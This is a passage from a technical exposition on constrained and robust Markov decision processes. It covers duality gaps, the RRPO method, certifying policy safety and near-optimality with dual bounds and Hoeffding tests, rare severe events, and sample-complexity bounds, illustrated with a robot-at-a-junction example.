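A mixture closes this gap. If the agent tosses a coin at the start and then either always stays or always tries to go, its worst-case reward is $19/11$ and its worst-case number of visits is $1/9$. With a known model, the recovery formula would turn this mixture into an equivalent stationary policy. Here the formula gives $q = 8/19$ if attempts succeed with probability $3/4$ and $q = 8/17$ if they succeed with probability $1/4$, so no single stationary policy matches the mixture in both models. Ma and colleagues also mention an earlier proof that the gap is zero for robust problems, but that proof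 uses a different policy space.

Their method, rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), avoids multipliers. It adapts CRPO, which switches between raising the reward and lowering a cost whose constraint is violated. RRPO treats the reward as another constraint with its own target. When it finds a policy that satisfies all the constraints within a tolerance, it updates that target. Otherwise, it improves a total that fails its constraint. It uses worst-case values throughout and returns the best feasible policy it has found.

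The experiment compared RRPO with CRPO in a grid world with a short route past obstacles and a longer, safer one. The agent never slipped during training but sometimes slipped during the test. RRPO stayed safe under this uncertainty, while CRPO, which ignores it, could violate the worst-case limit.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than for an ordinary CMDP. It requires accurate estimates of the worst-case values and a form of coverage in which every policy visits every state often enough under its own worst-case model. After $T$ rounds, the expected loss of reward is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest difference between any two models in the set. More training cannot remove this second term. The first version of the paper omitted it, and a revision added it after public reviewers found a mistake in the proof. In the two-state example, $c$ is 0.5 and the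 worst-case rewards of all policies lie within 0.55 of each other, so the guarantee is almost uninformative there unless the constant multiplying $c$ is small.

The duality gap does not prove that robust CMDPs are NP-hard, and Ma and colleagues point out that primal-dual algorithms might still converge to a global optimum. They also cite a method by Kitamura and colleagues (2025) that has no error term in $c$ but needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. This method also uses no multipliers and searches for the highest reward target that some feasible policy can reach.

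## Certifying that a policy is safe and near-optimal

Often a training method offers no guarantee or its assumptions did not hold, but an operator can still examine the trained policy itself. The operator needs separate evidence that the policy meets its limits and that no feasible policy is much better. At the junction, the permanent detour meets both limits but earns less than half of the optimum, while "always run" earns more than any feasible policy but collides in every episode.

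Suppose the robot at the junction enters the corridor with probability $x = 2/5$ and runs there with probability $y = 1/2$. This policy has a value of 2.0, and each of its expected costs is 0.2, which is 0.05 below the limit.

### Bracketing the optimum

Any feasible policy gives a lower bound on the constrained optimum $V^*$. Any nonnegative multipliers give an upper bound through the dual function $D(\lambda)$, the highest Lagrangian that any policy achieves:

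$$V_r(\pi) \ \le\ V^* \ \le\ D(\lambda).$$

The policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most $D(\lambda) - V_r(\pi)$. With the multipliers $(2.5, 2)$, running is worth 1.5 after the penalties, and walking and the detour are worth 1 each, so $D = 1.5 + 4.5/4 = 2.625$. This proves that the policy is within 0.625 of the optimum. With the multipliers $(3,2)$, the upper bound falls to 2.25 and the certified shortfall to 0.25, which is the true shortfall.

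The bracket holds however the operator found the policy and the multipliers. Even guessed multipliers are valid, although poor ones make the bracket wide. Its width has two parts:

$$D(\lambda) - V_r(\pi) = \bigl[D(\lambda) - L(\pi,\lambda)\bigr] + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(b_i - V_{c_i}(\pi)\bigr).$$

The bracketed term is how much better the best policy does in the weighted problem, and the sum adds up the slack under each limit times that limit's multiplier. With multipliers $(2.5,2)$, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.225. With $(3,2)$, they are 0 and 0.25, so the robot loses reward only because it stays below its limits. No policy that keeps both costs at or below 0.2 earns more reward.

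For a finite model and unrestricted policies, the duality gap is zero, so suitable multipliers can reduce the width of the bracket to zero. With a limited policy class, the gap may be positive. The robot that had to use one probability for both decisions had a duality gap of 0.5625 when the delay limit was lowered to $3/16$, so the certified bound on suboptimality is at least 0.5625 even for its best policy.

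### When the inner solver is wrong

To compute $D(\lambda)$, the operator has to solve an unconstrained problem to global optimality. Suppose the solver at $(2.5,2)$ wrongly returns "always walk". The Lagrangian of that policy is $3 - 2 + 4.5/4 = 2.125$. If the operator uses this number as the upper bound, they will conclude that the robot is within 0.125 of the optimum. But the true optimum is 2.25, so 2.125 is not an upper bound, and the robot's actual shortfall is 0.25, twice the certified amount.

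This kind of error always makes the policy look closer to optimal than it should. The Lagrangian of any single policy is at most $D(\lambda)$, so a worse inner solution gives a lower number, which may not be a valid upper bound. Finding a feasible policy worth more than 2.125 would reveal the error, but an operator who had such a policy would have little need for the certificate.

A training curve that has levelled off also does not prove that the inner solution is good. A softmax policy that runs in one corridor visit out of 10,000 has a gradient close to zero, so training can appear to have converged even though running is better. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the dual function requires a maximisation that is intractable for general classes of policies. Lu and colleagues update the multipliers with approximate inner solutions and prove that the method still converges,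 but their proof does not make the approximate Lagrangian an upper bound.

### Upper bounds that allow for error

If the solver's policy is provably within $e$ of the best, adding $e$ to the Lagrangian makes the bound valid again. "Always walk" is 0.5 below the best policy at $(2.5,2)$, so the correct bound is $2.125 + 0.5 = 2.625$.

Such a proof can come from data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy certificates, which are numbers computed during learning that bound, with high probability, how far the current policy falls short of the best one. Algorithms can compute them efficiently for finite unconstrained MDPs. The weighted problem is such an MDP when the multipliers are fixed, so an operator could add the certificate to an upper estimate of the Lagrangian to get a bound on $V^*$ that holds with high probability.

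Another way to bound $V^*$ from above is to check a proposed value $W(s)$ for each state against the inequality in the dual linear program. The inequality requires $W(s)$ to be at least the weighted reward of each action in $s$ plus the discounted average of $W$ over the next states. If $W$ satisfies it, the upper bound is the average of $W$ over the starting distribution plus $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$. A linear-programming solver normally returns a suitable $W$ together with the optimal occupancy measure. If $W$ violates the inequality by at most $e$ anywhere, adding $e/(1-\gamma)$ to it in every state makes it valid. With $\gamma = 0.99$, correcting a largest violation of 0.01 raises the bound by 1.

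In deep reinforcement learning, a network called a critic estimates values, but its estimates may not work as $W$. A critic usually estimates the value of the current policy, while $W$ must satisfy the inequality for every action in every state, including those the agent never tries. If the robot always walks, its critic will estimate the corridor's value as 1 under the multipliers $(2.5,2)$. Running there is worth 1.5, so the inequality is violated by 0.5, but the robot has no data that would show this violation.

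With finitely many actions, entropy regularisation alone can loosen the bound but keeps it valid, provided the solver maximises the regularised problem exactly. The entropy bonus is never negative, so the regularised dual function is at least as large as the ordinary one. At $(3,2)$, with a bonus weight of 0.1, it is about 2.36 instead of 2.25.

### Testing the limits from episodes

Feasibility is easier to establish, because it concerns only the policy at hand. The operator runs the policy for $n$ independent episodes and averages each cost. If every episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true expected cost exceeds the sample average by $h$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nh^2}$. With $m$ limits and a total permitted error probability of $\alpha$, each limit gets a share $\alpha/m$, so the test needs

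$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(m/\alpha)}{2h^2}.$$

For two limits, joint confidence of 95 per cent and a margin of 0.05, this is $\ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8$, or 738 episodes. The robot passes if both sample averages are at most 0.2. More limits add relatively few episodes, since the same episodes can be used to test all of them. Ten limits would need 1,060 episodes.

The confidence level limits the chance of accepting an unsafe policy, but a safe policy can still fail the test. The example robot's true costs are exactly 0.2, so each sample average exceeds 0.2 about half the time, and the robot passes on both limits in only about one in five attempts. With four times as many episodes (2,952), its chance of passing is at least 95 per cent.

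The optimal policy $x = y = 1/2$ would almost always fail, however many episodes the operator runs. It lies exactly on both limits, and a test that rarely accepts policies slightly over a limit must also rarely accept policies on it. A certifiable policy therefore has to leave some room. At the junction, a margin of $h$ under both limits lowers the best attainable value by $5h$, because the multipliers sum to 5:

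| Margin under each limit | Best value | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 738 |
| 0.02 | 2.15 | 4,612 |
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 18,445 |
| 0.005 | 2.225 | 73,778 |

Halving the loss of reward quadruples the number of episodes needed. If the operator also has to estimate the policy's reward to bracket the optimum, that estimate can take more episodes than the safety test. The reward at the junction ranges from 1 to 4, three times the range of a cost, so estimating it to the same accuracy takes nine times as many episodes.

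### What the test assumes

The policy has to be fixed before the test begins. Suppose an operator trains 20 unsafe policies, tests each on new episodes, and keeps any that passes. Each may have up to a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40 per cent. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates restores the guarantee, but each policy then needs 1,337 test episodes instead of 738. An agent that keeps learning during the test, or adjusts its multipliers after every episode, does not have a fixed policy, and its episodes are not independent.

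The certificate also depends on the environment staying the same, which no number of earlier test episodes can guarantee. If a quarter of the robot's episodes later start inside the corridor, the certified policy is there in 55 per cent of episodes and its collision cost rises from 0.2 to 0.275, above the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test into the fine-tuning of language models. The method splits the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate model on one of them. It uses a pessimistic cost limit during training because repeated evaluation on the same data makes a candidate look safer than it is. It then uses the other set to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and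 the operator may go back to the original model, which has not passed the test either.

They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability. The test uses the average score from a learned cost model, so it cannot detect harm that the score doesn't reflect. It is also a Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. They give Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, but the t-test needs far fewer samples because it uses the observed spread of the costs. For a junction robot with an average cost of 0.2, the t-test would need about 250 episodes to give the same margin of 0.05.

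### Rare and severe events

Using a t-test to save on test episodes can be dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose a robot crashes in one episode out of 1,000 on average, each crash has a cost of 300, and there are no other costs. Its expected cost per episode is 0.3, above the limit of 0.25. In 250 test episodes, it has a 78 per cent chance of never crashing. If it doesn't crash, the sample average and observed spread are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the unsafe robot passes.

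Hoeffding's inequality remains valid here because it uses the largest possible cost instead of the observed spread. But the number of episodes it requires grows with the square of that cost, so raising the maximum from 1 to 300 increases the requirement from 738 episodes to 66 million. Capping the recorded cost at 1 would bring the requirement back to 738, but it would also record a fatal crash as no worse than a scratch.

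Counting crashes without regard to their cost also gives only a weak guarantee unless the operator runs many episodes. If 738 episodes pass without a crash, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash probability is below about 0.4 per cent. A fleet that runs 100,000 episodes could still have about 400 crashes. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below one in 100,000, the operator would need about 300,000 episodes without a crash.

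*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) directly limits the probability that an episode's total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. This rules out policies whose average cost is acceptable but which exceed the threshold too often. When the permitted probability is small, verifying that a policy meets the limit still takes many samples.

### One data set for many policies

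A test based on episodes certifies only one policy, and testing another requires new data or part of the permitted error. Estimating the model avoids this. Suppose the operator knows everything about the junction except how often a detour leads into the corridor by mistake. After 29 detours without a mistake, the operator has 95 per cent confidence that the probability of one is below 10 per cent. The example policy then enters the corridor in at most 46 per cent of episodes, so each of its costs is at most 0.23 and it is certified. The same 29 detours can be used to test any other policy, including one chosen after seeing their outcomes.

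Lu and Yi do this for a whole model with finitely many states and actions. For every state and action, they use samples to build a set of plausible transition probabilities. They then include the remaining cost budget, rounded down, in the state and work backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the plausible probabilities that make a violation most likely. This gives an upper bound on each policy's violation probability. With high probability, the bounds hold for all the policies they consider at once, because they are all computed from the same sets.

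If no policy passes with a small safety margin, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED". Otherwise it returns a feasible policy that is within $\varepsilon$, plus the planner's own error, of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at least $\rho$ below the permitted one. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples is the sum of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for the reward} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2} \ \text{ for safety}.$$

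Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The safety term has fewer powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a probability is at most 1, while a total discounted reward can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, certifying safety to within 0.01 takes about as many samples as estimating reward to within 0.1.

The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation with a proven bound on its error. It bounds the number of samples needed, not the computing time, so finding the best policy under such constraints remains computationally hard.

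### What recent guarantees cover

Papers from 2026 use "certified" and "guaranteed" to mean different things. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts two kinds of guarantee. A high-probability guarantee, which Chittepu and colleagues use, means that the procedure returns an unsafe policy in at most, say, 5 per cent of its runs. Conformal methods instead bound the expected loss, averaged over runs.

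Neither the average guarantee nor the high-probability guarantee implies the other. With a cost limit of 0.25, a procedure that returns a policy with cost 0 in 75 per cent of runs and cost 1 in the rest meets the average guarantee, but a quarter of its policies far exceed the limit. A procedure that returns a policy with cost 0.25 in 95 per cent of runs and cost 1 in the rest meets the high-probability guarantee, but its average cost is 0.2875, which is above the limit.

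*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies the conformal approach to deciding whether to deploy a policy. It calibrates a safety predictor on policies with known results and bounds the chance of approving an unsafe one. This requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The paper lists biased selection and changing training conditions as violations, so submitting the most promising of many candidates breaks the assumption.

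*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) addresses learning from stored data. Its certificate bounds the composition of the training set but, as the paper stresses, not the behaviour of the policy trained on that set.

Some guarantees also cover the policies an agent uses while it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method executes satisfies the expected-cost limit. The cost of an individual episode may still exceed that limit.

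*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) describes a method that starts each new task with a policy known to be safe and gradually gives more weight to a better one. The proof relies on the cost of a mixture being linear in the weights. Suppose the junction robot's detour is known to have zero cost, and a mixture that gives a second policy weight 0.1 is known to have a cost of at most 0.12. Raising the weight to 0.2 then gives a cost of at most 0.24.

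Such bounds can be formally valid but too loose to be useful, so it helps to check them against much larger samples. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its safety certificates with estimates from ten million trajectories in each environment. The certificates were computed from far fewer trajectories, but they were valid in every case and closest to the estimates where safety was high.

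### The cost of learning a feasible policy

Testing a given policy does not depend on the number of states, but finding a near-optimal one usually does. Vaswani and colleagues consider a finite discounted CMDP with one constraint and a learner that can query a simulator. Rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of simulator queries needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward is

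$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ (relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \ \text{ (strict)}.$$

Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no excess. The Slater margin $\zeta$ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the limit. Both bounds have matching lower bounds, so a better algorithm or analysis could not remove the difference between them.

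With 1,000 states, five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relaxed formula gives 500 million queries. The strict formula gives 50 billion if $\zeta = 1$ and 5 trillion if $\zeta = 0.1$. By comparison, testing one fixed policy in this model against two cost limits, with a margin of 0.1, takes 18,445 episodes by Hoeffding's inequality, regardless of the number of states.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the difference with a choice between two actions. Written with costs, one action has a total reward of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and a cost $\zeta$ above the limit, and the other has no reward and a cost $\zeta$ below it. The best policy uses each half the time. Now suppose the learner overestimates the cautious action's cost by a small amount $e$. To stay within the limit according to its estimates, it has to use the cautious action with probability

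$$\frac{\zeta}{2\zeta - e} \ \approx\ \frac12 + \frac{e}{4\zeta},$$

and it loses about $He/(4\zeta)$ of reward.

With $H = 10$ and $e = 0.01$, the loss is about 0.025 for $\zeta = 1$ and 0.26 for $\zeta = 0.1$. When the two actions differ little in cost, the learner must change its behaviour a lot to correct a small apparent excess. A margin ten times smaller requires a cost estimate ten times more accurate, and therefore a hundred times as many samples.

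Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can loosen the limit slightly. The truly optimal policy remains acceptable despite the estimation error, so the learner does not have to give up reward. If it underestimates the cautious action's cost by $e$, its policy exceeds the true limit by only about $e/2$, whatever $\zeta$ is. Under strict feasibility, the learner has to tighten the limit by an amount of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. It does not need to know $\zeta$ beforehand, since Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two. But as $\zeta$ approaches zero, the number of samples it needs grows without bound.

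Liu and colleagues later obtained corresponding rates for a learner without a simulator. For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the limit in proportion to $\varepsilon\zeta$, and its strict bound has the same factor $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) shows upper bounds for $d$ constraints that multiply the relaxed rate by $d$ and the strict rate by $d^3$. The factor $d$ arises because the proof has to cover a grid of multiplier values, and this grid grows exponentially with $d$.

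The cubic growth is probably not inherent in the problem. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Bai and colleagues (2022) that grows only linearly in $d$ but has one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the earlier bound is smaller when there are four or more constraints, although Vaswani and colleagues point out that it also depends on other quantities that may be large.

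Most of these methods estimate a model from samples and then plan in it. A method that estimates policy gradients directly from episodes avoids storing a model but may need more data. Ding and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes for their sample-based primal-dual algorithms, and the guarantee applies to the average over all the policies in the run. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^4$ is 100 million, compared with 10,000 for $1/\varepsilon^2$.
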